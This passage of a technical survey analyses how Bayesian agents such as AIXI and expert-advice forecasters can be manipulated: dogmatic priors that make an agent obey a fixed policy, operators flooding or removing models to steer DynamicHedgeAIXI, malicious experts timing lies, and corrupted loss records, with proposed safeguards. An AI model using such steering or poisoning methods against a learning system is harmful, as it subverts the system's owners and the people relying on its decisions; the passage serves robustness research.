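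For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m rounds, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies look equally good. Suppose AIXI has two actions per round and lives for ten rounds. The designer replaces each environment with 1,024 equally weighted versions, one for each possible set of rounds in which the two actions are swapped. In every round, half of the versions swap the actions, and AIXI can't predict later swaps from earlier ones. It therefore expects the same reward whatever it does, and its behaviour depends entirely on the rule for breaking ties. If AIXI lives longer than the designer planned for, its later actions matter again.

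Leike's thesis describes a third case, which targets AIXI*tl*, a computable approximation of AIXI. This agent looks for programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate the reward they will earn, and follows the one with the highest estimate. The designer supplies a universal machine that first spends some time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high estimate if it found one. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine always gives the same results as an ordinary one. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no proof can rule out the impossible estimate. AIXI*tl* therefore verifies no programs, however long it searches.

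### Measures of intelligence and optimality

The choice of prior also affects how well AIXI appears to perform. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring the intelligence of a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π),

where w_ν is the weight of environment ν and V_ν(π) is the value of following π in it. This is the same quantity that AIXI maximizes, so AIXI has the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior.

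With a different prior, the ranking can reverse. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses another prior. An examiner can also make an unmodified AIXI score badly by choosing the test's weights. If AIXI's first action would be A, the examiner can put a weight of 0.99 on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after A and 1 forever after any other action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. On some tests of this kind, a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

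Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment leads both policies to the first point where they act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival therefore does worse in that environment.

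### Forcing the agent to explore

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future must start collecting rewards early, before it has learned enough to correct its prior. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, explains that a Bayesian agent will eventually judge its current policy good enough and stop exploring.

One remedy is to add exploration that the agent would not choose from its own calculations. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp has exploration phases in which it chooses actions for the information it expects to gain. Its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero whichever universal machine the designer chose. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed optimism, in which the agent acts on a favourable candidate that the data have not yet ruled out. A false threat of punishment then does not deter the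 agent as long as a more attractive candidate remains.

In Thompson sampling, a third approach, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) make each period long enough to include nearly all of the discounted value. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every environment in its set.

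Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, each draw has a 9.1% chance of picking an ordinary environment instead of the punishing one. If deviating is optimal in every ordinary environment, the first deviation takes 11 draws on average. With ε = 0.001 it takes 1,001 draws on average, or about 460,000 rounds if each period lasts 459 rounds. The designer can no longer make the agent obey forever, but can still delay the first deviation for as long as they like. The theorem doesn't limit this delay because it gives no rate of convergence.

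Thompson sampling can also lose more reward by exploring than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a set of bandits in which the first arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose n is 1,000, the first arm gives 0.999 and each reward counts for 99% as much as the one before. Over 1,000 rounds, a Bayesian agent stays with the first arm and earns 1 unit less than it would have from the best arm. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

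### Traps

In that example, the agent can stop after a bad choice. A trap is a part of the environment that the agent cannot leave, however bad the rewards are. The zero rewards after a deviation in ν are also an imaginary trap.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per round and has never pulled a certain lever. In one candidate environment, pulling it permanently raises the reward to 0.9 per round, and in the other it ends all rewards. The candidates are otherwise identical, so the agent can only learn which is true by pulling the lever. If it gives the fatal candidate a weight of q, its expected reward after pulling is 0.9(1 − q) per round, so a Bayesian agent pulls if q is below about 0.44. A designer can therefore make the agent avoid the lever by setting q to 0.5, even if the lever is harmless, or pull it by setting q to 0.1, even if it is fatal.

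Forced exploration and optimism both make the agent pull the lever whatever q is. Under Thompson sampling, the agent pulls it after about 100 draws on average even if q is 0.99. These methods stop a false threat from deterring the agent, but they also lead it into a real trap, because the agent's evidence before pulling the lever is the same in both cases. An agent that can consult someone who already knows what the lever does avoids this dilemma but has to trust the adviser.

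Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. Once the agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so each counts as optimal. To meet the guarantee, the agent must explore every trap in case it contains something valuable. For total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, they have to assume that the environment is recoverable, meaning that an agent that acts badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy loses less and less compared with one that followed that policy throughout. Leike and Hutter similarly criticize BayesExp for taking exploratory actions despite assigning a very high probability to extreme losses or danger.

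Stronger guarantees don't remove the danger. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, its value converges to the optimum with probability one in every computable environment. The version of Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues studied does not achieve this. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that any agent with this property eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become impossible to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. The theorem excludes agents that receive near-maximal rewards forever, since they could stop exploring. The result holds without that exception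 for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

### Are such priors too unnatural to matter?

Arguably, nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident. If the shortest program for the punishing environment takes 100 bits on an ordinary machine, that environment has weight 2^(−100), and the threat has practically no effect on what AIXI does. The designer has to raise that weight to 1/2. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their two priors are unnatural, and hope that these examples will help in the search for a natural one.

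That search has not produced an agreed standard. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, using a stable set of probabilities over all machines, but proved that no such set exists. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and some reference machine. For ε = 0.1, programs written for the ordinary machine need at most four extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε. The test would therefore exclude a dogmatic machine built for a complicated policy but might accept one built for a simple policy such as "do nothing". The test also requires choosing a reference machine, which raises the original problem again.

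The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that such a prior would arise by accident, but it does little to rule out a designer choosing one to make the agent obey, since the construction works for any computable policy and requires no knowledge of the true environment. A milder version of the problem arises even without a hostile designer. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments because it stops exploring too soon.

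### Several agents and self-prediction

The problem also arises when several Bayesian agents interact. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. They prove that for any environment and any choice of one deterministic policy per agent, there are beliefs under which every agent considers its own policy the best and never observes anything to contradict this. The result also holds for agents that do not predict themselves.

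Self-prediction may make the trap worse. An ordinary dogmatic agent believes that deviating would cause a disaster. An agent that predicts itself can also treat deviating as evidence that it is in a low-reward world, even if the deviation causes nothing.

Meulemans and colleagues also give an example in which prior weight decides whether two agents cooperate. The agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They care only about the current round. Each agent's candidates are strategies for its opponent, plus an environment that copies the agent's own move. The copying environment has prior weight α, and the other candidates together give an endless run of defections a probability of m. The agents settle on cooperation if α is above m/(1 + m) and on defection if it is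 below. If m is 1/4, the threshold is 0.2. The copying environment is false, because the opponent chooses separately, but giving it a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.19 makes both agents better off.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to agents that predict themselves, but note that exploring this way could leave an agent permanently unable to act. They consider finding a safe way to explore that also corrects dogmatic beliefs an open problem.

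## An operator who adds models while the agent runs

AIXI's list of candidate models includes every computable environment from the start. An agent that runs on a real computer needs a much shorter list, and its designer may discover later that something important is missing. Yang-Zhao and colleagues therefore built DynamicHedgeAIXI, an approximation of AIXI that lets a human operator add environment models while it runs. The operator's influence depends mostly on how much weight a new model gets when it is added. Under their rule, an operator who adds enough models at once can give them most of the total weight before any of them has made a prediction.

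### Experts that sometimes abstain

The entry rule comes from work on specialists, which are experts that predict in some rounds and abstain in others. A model of thunderstorms, for example, might abstain in winter. Yoav Freund and three colleagues introduced specialists in 1997 and compared the agent with each specialist only over the rounds in which that specialist predicts. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, credit Freund and his colleagues with the algorithm for log loss and extend it to a wider class of losses.

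The method treats an absent expert as if it had made the agent's own prediction. That prediction is an average over all the experts, including the absent one, but it can be calculated from the experts that are present. Suppose two experts with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and a third with a weight of 0.5 is absent. The weighted average of the first two is 0.68, and assigning 0.68 to the third leaves the average unchanged. If it rains, the absent expert keeps its weight of 0.5 because its assigned prediction was the same as the agent's. The other two weights become 0.353 and 0.147.

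An absent expert counts as having the same loss as the agent, so the rounds it misses cancel out of the comparison. In the rounds when expert i predicts, the agent's total log loss therefore exceeds the expert's by at most the usual ln(1/w_i).

A newcomer can be treated as a specialist that abstained until it arrived. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* uses this idea in an algorithm called GrowingHedge. A newcomer enters with the weight

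ν × exp(−η × agent's total loss so far),

where ν is a positive number that the agent can choose when the newcomer arrives. From then on, for log loss and other exp-concave losses, the agent's excess over newcomer i is at most ln(S/ν_i)/η, where S is the sum of ν over all experts that have entered so far. With log loss, η = 1 and ν = 1 for everyone, this is the logarithm of the number of experts.

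### The newcomer's share

Suppose ten models each start with a weight of 1 and the agent uses log loss with η = 1. Before rescaling, each model's weight equals the probability it has assigned to the whole record so far. The average of these weights is the mixture's probability for the record, exp(−L), where L is the agent's total loss so far. The ten weights therefore add up to 10 exp(−L).

A new model enters with weight exp(−L), where L is the agent's cumulative loss, as if it had performed exactly as well as the agent. The existing models have a total weight of 10 exp(−L), so one new model gets exp(−L)/(11 exp(−L)), or 1/11, of the new total. Ten new models added at once would together get 10/20, or half.

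When m new models join n original ones, the new models together get m/(n + m) of the weight, however long the agent has been running. For example, if ten new models join ten original ones, a model that had 99% of the weight after 10,000 rounds drops to 49.5%.

The rule does prevent an operator from raising a new model's entry weight by tailoring the model to earlier data, because that weight doesn't depend on how well the model fits the data.

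Flooding also does little harm to an agent that only predicts, though the risk is greater for one that acts. After m new models are added, the n original models together keep n/(n + m) of the weight, so the additions can raise the agent's total log loss by at most ln((n + m)/n). With ten original models, this limit is 0.69 nats for ten new models and 4.6 nats for 990.

### From weights to actions

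In DynamicHedgeAIXI, each model comes with its own policy. Yang-Zhao and colleagues set both η and ν to 1, and each step works as follows:

1. For each possible action, every model gives an estimate of the total reward up to a planning horizon of H steps, assuming that its own policy chooses the later actions.
2. The agent averages these estimates by weight and takes the action with the highest average.
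3. A reward arrives, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule according to how well each model predicted that reward.
4. Any model that the operator adds enters with the weight exp(−L). Any model that leaves the list loses its weight for good.

Suppose estimates can range from 0 to 10, and all ten original models estimate the value of action A at 5 and action B at 3. The operator adds a model that estimates A at 0 and B at 10. The averages become 4.5 for A and 3.6 for B, so the agent still chooses A. With three such models, the averages become 3.8 and 4.6, and the agent switches to B. B then yields less than the added models predicted, so their weights fall.

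The operator can do more lasting harm by adding seven models that value A at 0 but B, correctly, at 3. The average for A falls to 2.9, so the agent chooses B. All 17 models make the same predictions about B, so their weights never change and the agent has no reason to return to A. This has the same effect as the dogmatic prior, but in an agent that was already running well.

Random exploration could expose these models. In the experiments, the agent took a random action with a probability that started near 1. In two of the three domains, this probability shrank by 0.01% per step, so after 100,000 steps it was about one in 22,000. Random exploration is therefore unlikely to expose models that an operator adds after that point.

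### The value bound

Yang-Zhao and colleagues compare the agent with an admissible sequence of supplied models. Such a sequence names one available model for each step and can switch only to a model that has just arrived. Their main guarantee is

Σ_t E[(V_t − V*_t)²] ≤ 4kH³r_max² ln|M|.

The symbols have these meanings:

- V_t is the agent's estimate, at step t, of its total reward up to the horizon.
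- V*_t is the estimate given by the sequence's model for that step, under that model's own policy.
- k counts the stretches during which the sequence stays with one model. The theorem defines k as the number of switches, but the bound would then be zero for a sequence that never switches, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues add up one term per stretch in their proof.
- H is the planning horizon and r_max is the largest possible reward in one step.
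- |M| is the number of models ever supplied, including those no longer on the list.

For three stretches, a horizon of 10, rewards up to 1 and 20 models, the bound is about 36,000. Over a million steps, the average squared error is at most 0.036, or a typical error of about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 10. The bound is uninformative for the first 360 steps or so, because the squared error cannot be much above 100 per step anyway. Increasing the number of models from 20 to 2,000 raises the bound by a factor of only 2.5.

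The E in the formula is an expectation under the supplied models, so the guarantee assumes that the data come from them. Hutter's earlier theorem for a fixed set includes a KL divergence term for wrong candidates, but this theorem does not. If every supplied model is wrong, the value bound does not apply to the real environment. The agent still has the GrowingHedge bound, which holds for any data but only compares the agent's reward predictions with those of the supplied models. Even when the value bound applies, it concerns estimates of reward and does not show that the agent earns as much as it could.

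The bound also appears not to hold for the algorithm. In step 3, the agent scores a model only on its reward prediction, which the model makes after it receives the new state. Suppose two models both predict that a taxi earns 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere. One correctly gives a 90% chance that driving east leads to the station, and the other gives 10%. Both predict the reward perfectly once the taxi's new position is known, so neither ever loses weight. If they start with equal weights, the agent keeps estimating the chance at 50%. Its total squared error grows with the number of steps, while the bound stays fixed.

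Yang-Zhao and colleagues score models only on how well they predict rewards, so that the weights reflect what matters for the agent's goal. In their experiments, the models learned from data how actions change the state, which should reduce errors about state changes. But an operator who can supply fixed models could give them false predictions about where actions lead, and the models would lose no weight for it. To prevent this, the agent would also have to score predictions of the next state, which is harder when each model divides the world into different states.

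Admissible sequences also never return to an older model. If the environment changes back to an earlier pattern, the model that described it may have almost no weight left. GrowingMarkovHedge, another algorithm in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, can redistribute a fraction 1/t of the weight among all models at step t. Each return to an older model then adds at most ln|M| + ln t to the limit on excess log loss, and the whole run adds a single ln T. With 20 models, a return at step 10,000 adds at most 12.2 nats.

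### Removing and resubmitting models

An operator who also decides which models to remove has much more influence. Suppose one of the ten original models has 99% of the weight, and the operator removes it and adds a new one. The nine remaining original models have a combined weight of 0.1 exp(−L) and the new model has exp(−L), so the new model gets 1/1.1, or 91%, of the total. The GrowingHedge bound still holds, because the agent's regret to the removed model stops accumulating when the operator removes it.

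The agent can prevent this by removing only the model with the lowest weight, as it did in the experiments. However, this rule could discard a model that is useful only in rare situations that have not yet occurred.

Removal also lets an operator clear a model's bad record. If the operator removes a discredited model and adds it back under a new name, it gets a new weight of exp(−L). With ten original models, its share is 1/11 the first time and 1/12 the second, provided it has lost nearly all its weight before each removal. By the hundredth time, its share is 1/110. A hundred such entries can add at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats, to a predictor's total loss, but they also reduce the share of any good model added later.

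### Experiments with a helpful supply

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in three simulated domains:

- In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played at random except that it repeated rock after winning with rock.
- In the taxi task, the agent picked up a passenger on a grid of two by five squares and drove to a destination.
- In the epidemic task, it could vaccinate or quarantine people in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts, but saw only partial test results.

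Each supplied model used a set of yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the opponent had just played rock. A program stood in for the human operator and drew these questions from an informative and an uninformative pool. The share from the informative pool started at 0.05 and rose by 0.05 every 4,000 steps, when a new model replaced the one with the lowest weight. The agent had at most ten models, and each new one first trained on the previous 4,000 steps. In rock-paper-scissors, each model used only two questions and the program rounded the number of informative ones down, so no model had an informative question until step 36,000.

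Two of the three baselines, U-Tree and PARSS-DT, build decision trees by adding one question at a time. The third, HedgeAIXI, is the same as DynamicHedgeAIXI, except that each new model gets the weight of the model it replaces.

In results averaged over five random seeds, DynamicHedgeAIXI and HedgeAIXI did far better than the two tree methods on the taxi and epidemic tasks. Both started slowly because the first models were poor. DynamicHedgeAIXI then improved faster than HedgeAIXI, especially on the taxi task. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute HedgeAIXI's delay to the low weights that its new models inherited. The comparison is also evidence that an agent improves more slowly when it gives good new models too little weight.

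In rock-paper-scissors, both agents were less stable than U-Tree, although DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest that DynamicHedgeAIXI was unstable early on because weight often shifted to new models. In one run of the epidemic task, the leading model's weight fell sharply whenever a new model entered, and then the weights quickly settled on the best model. A new model took the lead twice between steps 40,000 and 60,000.

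These results show that the entry rule helps when the supply is improving. Yang-Zhao and colleagues designed their simulated supply to improve and did not test a hostile or careless operator. They name the burden on the human expert as a key limitation and suggest generating some of the questions automatically, which would also make it easier to submit many models at once.

### Limiting what newcomers can do

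The GrowingHedge bound holds for any positive ν, so an agent can give new models less weight without losing its guarantee. The table is an illustration based on the bound, using settings that Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not test. It assumes ten original models with ν = 1. The last column gives the time a better new model needs to catch up with an existing model that has nearly all the weight, if the new model gains 0.1 nats per step.

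| ν for newcomers | Share of one newcomer | Share of ten newcomers | Most that ten can cost a predictor, in nats | Steps to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 0.69 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.10 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 | 69 |

Reducing ν a hundredfold therefore delays a good model by 46 steps in this example. That delay matters little if the agent runs for thousands of steps, but it matters a lot if the agent needs the new model immediately.

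An operator can overcome a low ν by submitting enough models, so the agent could also cap each supplier's total ν. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* considers a rule under which each batch of newcomers shares one unit. A batch's size then doesn't affect its total share, but the ten original models also count as one batch, so a single newcomer arriving next would get half the weight. The operator could also get another unit by submitting another batch one round later.

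Giving each supplier one quota for the whole run avoids both problems. Suppose the original models keep ten units and each supplier gets one. A single supplier can then add at most ln 1.1, or 0.10 nats, to a predictor's loss, no matter how many models it submits or when. A supplier that uses half its remaining quota on each model never runs out, but its tenth model enters with ν = 1/1,024 and needs about 90 steps to catch up in the example above. Resubmitted models must count against the quota, and the quota fails if one supplier can register under many names.

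The agent also needs a safeguard against the removal of models. It could set the new model's share directly to ν/S and keep counting removed models in S. In the example where the operator removes the trusted model, the new model would then get about 9% of the weight instead of 91%.

A third option is probation, in which the agent scores a new model's predictions for a while before letting them influence any decision. If the new model does 0.1 nats per step worse than the agent over 50 steps, it enters with exp(−5), or 0.7%, of the usual weight. If it does 0.1 nats per step better, it enters with 148 times the usual weight and gets 94% of the total when it joins ten original models. The drawback is that the agent can't use the better model during those 50 steps and loses up to 5 nats as a result.

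Probation would expose the seven models that undervalued action A, because the agent would still be choosing A and would see that their reward predictions were wrong. It would miss a model that predicted A's rewards correctly during the 50 steps but wrongly predicted that they would stop afterward.

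## A malicious expert against multiplicative weights

A supplier who can't add or remove candidates may still control what one of them predicts. That expert can forecast well until the forecaster trusts it and then start to lie, which probation on entry doesn't prevent. The harm it can do depends on whether it can react to its current weight and on how the forecaster's learning rate changes over time.

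### The game

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster with two experts. In each round, both experts predict whether an outcome will be 0 or 1. The honest expert is right with probability μ, independently each time. The malicious expert knows μ and the true outcome, and chooses whether to lie. It aims only to make the forecaster lose, unlike an expert who misreports to gain credit.

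The forecaster publishes the weighted average of the two predictions, so its absolute loss equals the combined weight of the experts who were wrong. It updates the weights by Hedge, which here multiplies each wrong expert's weight by a penalty factor ε = exp(−η). For example, ε = 0.5 corresponds to η ≈ 0.69. Let ρ be the malicious expert's share of the weight.

| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Forecaster's loss | Excess over the honest expert's loss | Change in ρ |
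|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | ρ | +ρ | Falls |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | 0 | None |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | 0 | None |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | 1 − ρ | −ρ | Rises |

The malicious expert therefore does extra harm only in rounds when it loses weight by lying, and it can regain weight only by making the forecaster more accurate than the honest expert.

### Plans fixed in advance

Etesami and colleagues prove that always lying is close to optimal for a malicious expert that must commit to its whole sequence of lies and truths before the first round. They also prove that the forecaster's average loss then approaches 1 − μ, the same as the honest expert's. With equal starting weights and ε = 0.5, each time the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight ρ falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. These weights sum to about 1.26, so a constant liar can add at most about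 1.26 to the forecaster's total loss beyond the honest expert's, however long the game lasts.

Mixing in some truths does slightly more harm than lying constantly. Etesami and colleagues propose a plan that, for μ = 0.8, repeats one lie and four truths for the first half of the game, then lies throughout the second half. In short simulated games, it did almost as much harm as the best fixed plan, but its advantage over constant lying becomes negligible as the game gets longer. With a fixed plan, the malicious expert can't respond to the honest expert's errors, so it can't time its lies for when its own weight is high.

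Etesami and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights are not very robust, because a naive liar does nearly as much harm as a clever one. However, the forecaster's long-run loss is no higher than with the honest expert alone, so neither liar does much harm.

### Lying while trusted

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, let the malicious expert react to everything that has happened so far. They give it a simple strategy:

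1. At its starting weight ρ, it lies until a round in which the honest expert is right. The forecaster then loses ρ more than the honest expert, and the malicious expert's weight falls to g(ρ) = ερ/(ερ + 1 − ρ).
2. It tells the truth until the honest expert errs. The forecaster then loses g(ρ) less than the honest expert, and the malicious expert's weight returns to ρ.
3. It starts again.

Each cycle costs the forecaster ρ − g(ρ) more than it costs the honest expert. The first step takes 1/μ rounds on average and the second takes 1/(1 − μ), which add up to 1/(μ(1 − μ)). The forecaster's long-run loss per round is therefore

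1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ)).

For μ = 0.8, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the malicious expert's weight falls to 1/3 and a cycle takes 6.25 rounds. The loss rate is 0.2 + 0.16 × 1/6, or about 0.227, compared with 0.20 for the honest expert alone. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds about 267 units of loss. The malicious expert lies in 20% of rounds, so its record is as good as the honest expert's.

Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no reactive strategy can push the long-run loss rate above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here. The formula gives this value when ρ − g(ρ) is 1, which would require the malicious expert to have all the weight whenever it lied and none whenever it told the truth. A very harsh penalty comes close to this. With ε = 0.0001 and a starting weight of 0.99, the weight swings between 0.99 and about 0.01, and the loss rate is 0.357.

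With ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the simple strategy is the best possible in the long run, although Bayraktar and colleagues do not show this. The malicious expert's weight can only be 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/5 and so on, and neighbouring values differ by at most 1/6. The expert loses weight in at most 80% of the rounds in which it lies and regains weight in 20% of the rounds in which it tells the truth, so it completes at most 0.16 cycles of losing and regaining weight per round on average. The highest possible long-run loss rate is therefore 0.227. For a game of fixed length, Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the best strategy by working backwards from the last round.

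### Why the regret bound still holds

With two experts and 10,000 rounds, the malicious expert causes 267 units of regret, while the tuned Hedge bound of √(T ln N / 2) is 59. This is possible because the tuned bound requires a learning rate η of about 0.024, or ε = 0.977. With a fixed ε of 0.5, the ηT/8 term in the general bound grows linearly with the number of rounds, allowing about 0.087 of extra loss per round.

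A multiplicative version of the guarantee is slightly tighter. The following calculation applies the standard proof to this game and does not come from either paper. Let L_H be the honest expert's total loss and w its starting weight.

1. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the sum of the weights by 1 − (1 − ε) × (forecaster's loss), which is at most exp(−(1 − ε) × (forecaster's loss)).
2. At the end, that sum is at least the honest expert's part of it, w × ε^(L_H).
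3. Comparing the two and taking logarithms, the forecaster's total loss is at most (ln(1/ε) × L_H + ln(1/w))/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.5, the forecaster loses at most 1.386 times as much as the honest expert, plus a constant of 1.39. When μ = 0.8, the honest expert's loss rate is 0.2, so the forecaster's long-run loss rate is at most 1.386 × 0.2 = 0.277. This is above the 0.227 that the malicious expert can achieve but well below the bound of 1 − μ² = 0.36, which is tighter only if ε is below about 0.27.

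A multiplicative guarantee works well if the honest expert rarely errs. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) considers an adversary that must let at least one expert make at most k mistakes. With 16 experts, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, the bound above limits the forecaster's total loss to 19.4, even if the other 15 experts are malicious and however many rounds are played.

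Bayesian updating under log loss also limits the damage a malicious expert can do. If the honest expert states probabilities and starts with half the weight, the agent's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most 0.69 nats, even if the malicious expert reacts to the weights.

### A learning rate that shrinks

Bayraktar and colleagues also study a forecaster whose learning rate falls over time, with η_t = √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t. They conclude that the long-run loss rate returns to 1 − μ. A theorem they cite from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi limits the excess over 10,000 rounds to 118. Each error changes the weights less as the rounds go on, so the malicious expert gains less from each cycle. Repeating the cycle near equal weights would add about 19 units over 10,000 rounds instead of 267.

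That theorem applies to a forecaster that recomputes each expert's weight in every round as exp(−η_t × total loss so far). The update that Bayraktar and colleagues print instead multiplies the previous weight by exp(−η_t × latest loss). Under this update, early errors count for more than later ones because the forecaster penalized them at a higher learning rate.

With this second rule, the paper's conclusion fails, as a simple plan for μ = 0.8 shows. The malicious expert tells the truth for the first 6,400 of 10,000 rounds, gains a lead of about 75 nats, and then lies in the remaining 3,600. Its lead lasts almost until the end because the later penalties are so small. The forecaster's loss rate is close to 0.36, even though the malicious expert could have fixed this plan in advance. If the forecaster recomputes the weights from the whole record, the lead is gone after 1,600 lies. The forecaster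 then follows the honest expert and, like that expert, loses about 2,000 units in total.

A shrinking learning rate makes the forecaster react slowly when the world changes. Suppose two experts who each err on 20% of rounds have made equally many errors after 10,000 rounds, and one of them then starts to err on 50%. With ε = 0.5, its weight falls below 1% after about 22 rounds on average. With the shrinking rate, this takes about 670. If the failing expert had been ahead by 1,000 errors, both forecasters would favour it for about another 3,300 rounds, because both rely on total errors. A forecaster can adapt faster by moving a little weight back to every expert in each round, but a malicious expert would then regain some weight without having to tell the truth.

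### Corrupted records

An attacker may instead tamper with the forecaster's records of how well the experts did. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, analyse a case in which the experts' true losses come from a fixed random process, and the best expert's average loss is lower than any other's by at least Δ. An adversary changes the losses the forecaster sees, but not the losses the forecaster incurs. The corruption level C is the largest change to any expert's loss in each round, summed over all rounds.

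If the forecaster knows Δ, it can use Hedge with η = Δ/2. The proof that this works takes three steps:

1. A version of the Hedge bound limits regret on the corrupted record to ln N/η plus η times a sum of squared differences between the experts' losses and the best expert's.
2. Each squared difference is at most 1, and following any other expert costs at least Δ on average, so this sum is at most the true regret divided by Δ.
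3. The corruption can hide at most 2C of regret.

Together these give (true regret) ≤ ln N/η + 2C + (η/Δ) × (true regret). With η = Δ/2, the expected regret is at most 4 ln N/Δ + 4C, however long the game lasts. For ten experts, Δ = 0.1 and C = 50, this bound is 292. The ordinary tuned bound plus 2C is lower for games of up to about 32,000 rounds.

Amir and colleagues' main result is that a forecaster can keep its regret to the order of ln N/Δ + C without knowing Δ or C. It recomputes the weights from the whole record with η_t = √(ln N / t), though the constants in the proof are much larger. No forecaster can avoid the dependence on C. If one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, an adversary can hide both experts' losses for the first C rounds, so the forecaster has to guess and loses C/2 on average over those rounds.

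They also show that carrying the weights forward, as in the update that failed above, makes early corruption more harmful. Suppose Δ is 0.1, and for 100 rounds the adversary makes the better of two experts always look wrong and the other always look right. With recomputed weights, the better expert makes up the deficit after about 1,000 more rounds, which adds about 100 units to the forecaster's loss. With carried-forward weights, the recovery takes about 12,000 rounds and adds about 1,200 units. In Amir and colleagues' simulations, carrying the weights forward worked better without corruption but much worse with it.

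These bounds help only if the total corruption C, which measures how much the attacker interferes, is small compared with the number of rounds. An attacker that interferes at a steady rate makes C grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The Influence Limiter, by contrast, is a rule the forecaster uses to cap the total damage.

### Limited and unlimited adversaries

*Prediction against a limited adversary* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2020) studies an attacker that can pick one expert in each round and decide whether it is right or wrong, with no limit on the total number of rounds it interferes in. The attacker and the forecaster both know how accurate the experts are without interference. The attacker must choose before seeing the outcomes or which expert the forecaster follows. If the forecaster plays optimally, its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

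One of their examples shows that such a result may guarantee little. Without interference, one of three experts is always wrong and the other two are always right. Each round, the attacker picks one of the two good experts at random and makes it wrong. The forecaster can do no better than guess which one to follow, so it is wrong in about 5,000 of 10,000 rounds instead of none. Its regret is only about 40, because regret is measured against the best expert, and the attack makes both good experts wrong in about half the rounds too.

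The Hedge bound implies that an optimal forecaster's regret has the same square-root limit even when the attacker controls every expert. In *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, Calder and Drenska (2026) found the exact leading term of this regret for five experts in a game that ends with probability δ after each round. The term is about 0.613/√δ, compared with 0.354/√δ for two experts. For a game that lasts 10,000 rounds on average, the leading term is about 61 units of regret with five experts and 35 with two.

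Most of these results assume that losses have a fixed upper limit. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) drops this assumption, as is necessary for trading strategies that occasionally lose enormous sums. It shows that how a forecaster adapts its learning rate can be a weakness. Two earlier algorithms ignore extreme losses when updating the weights but still use the squares of those losses to set the learning rate, so a single very large loss can make the forecaster learn too slowly afterwards. In the paper's algorithm, a very large loss affects the learning rate only in proportion to its size.

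## Forecasters who misreport to gain weight

Many experts want more influence over the agent but don't want to harm it. A pollster, for example, can win more business if a website that combines polls gives it a high rating. Such an expert reports whatever it expects will raise its weight, which may differ from what it believes. Ordinary regret is then not very informative, because it compares the agent with the experts' reports rather than with what they knew. Whether an expert can gain weight by lying depends on how the agent updates its weights, so the agent can try to choose an update rule that rewards honesty.

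### Beliefs and reports

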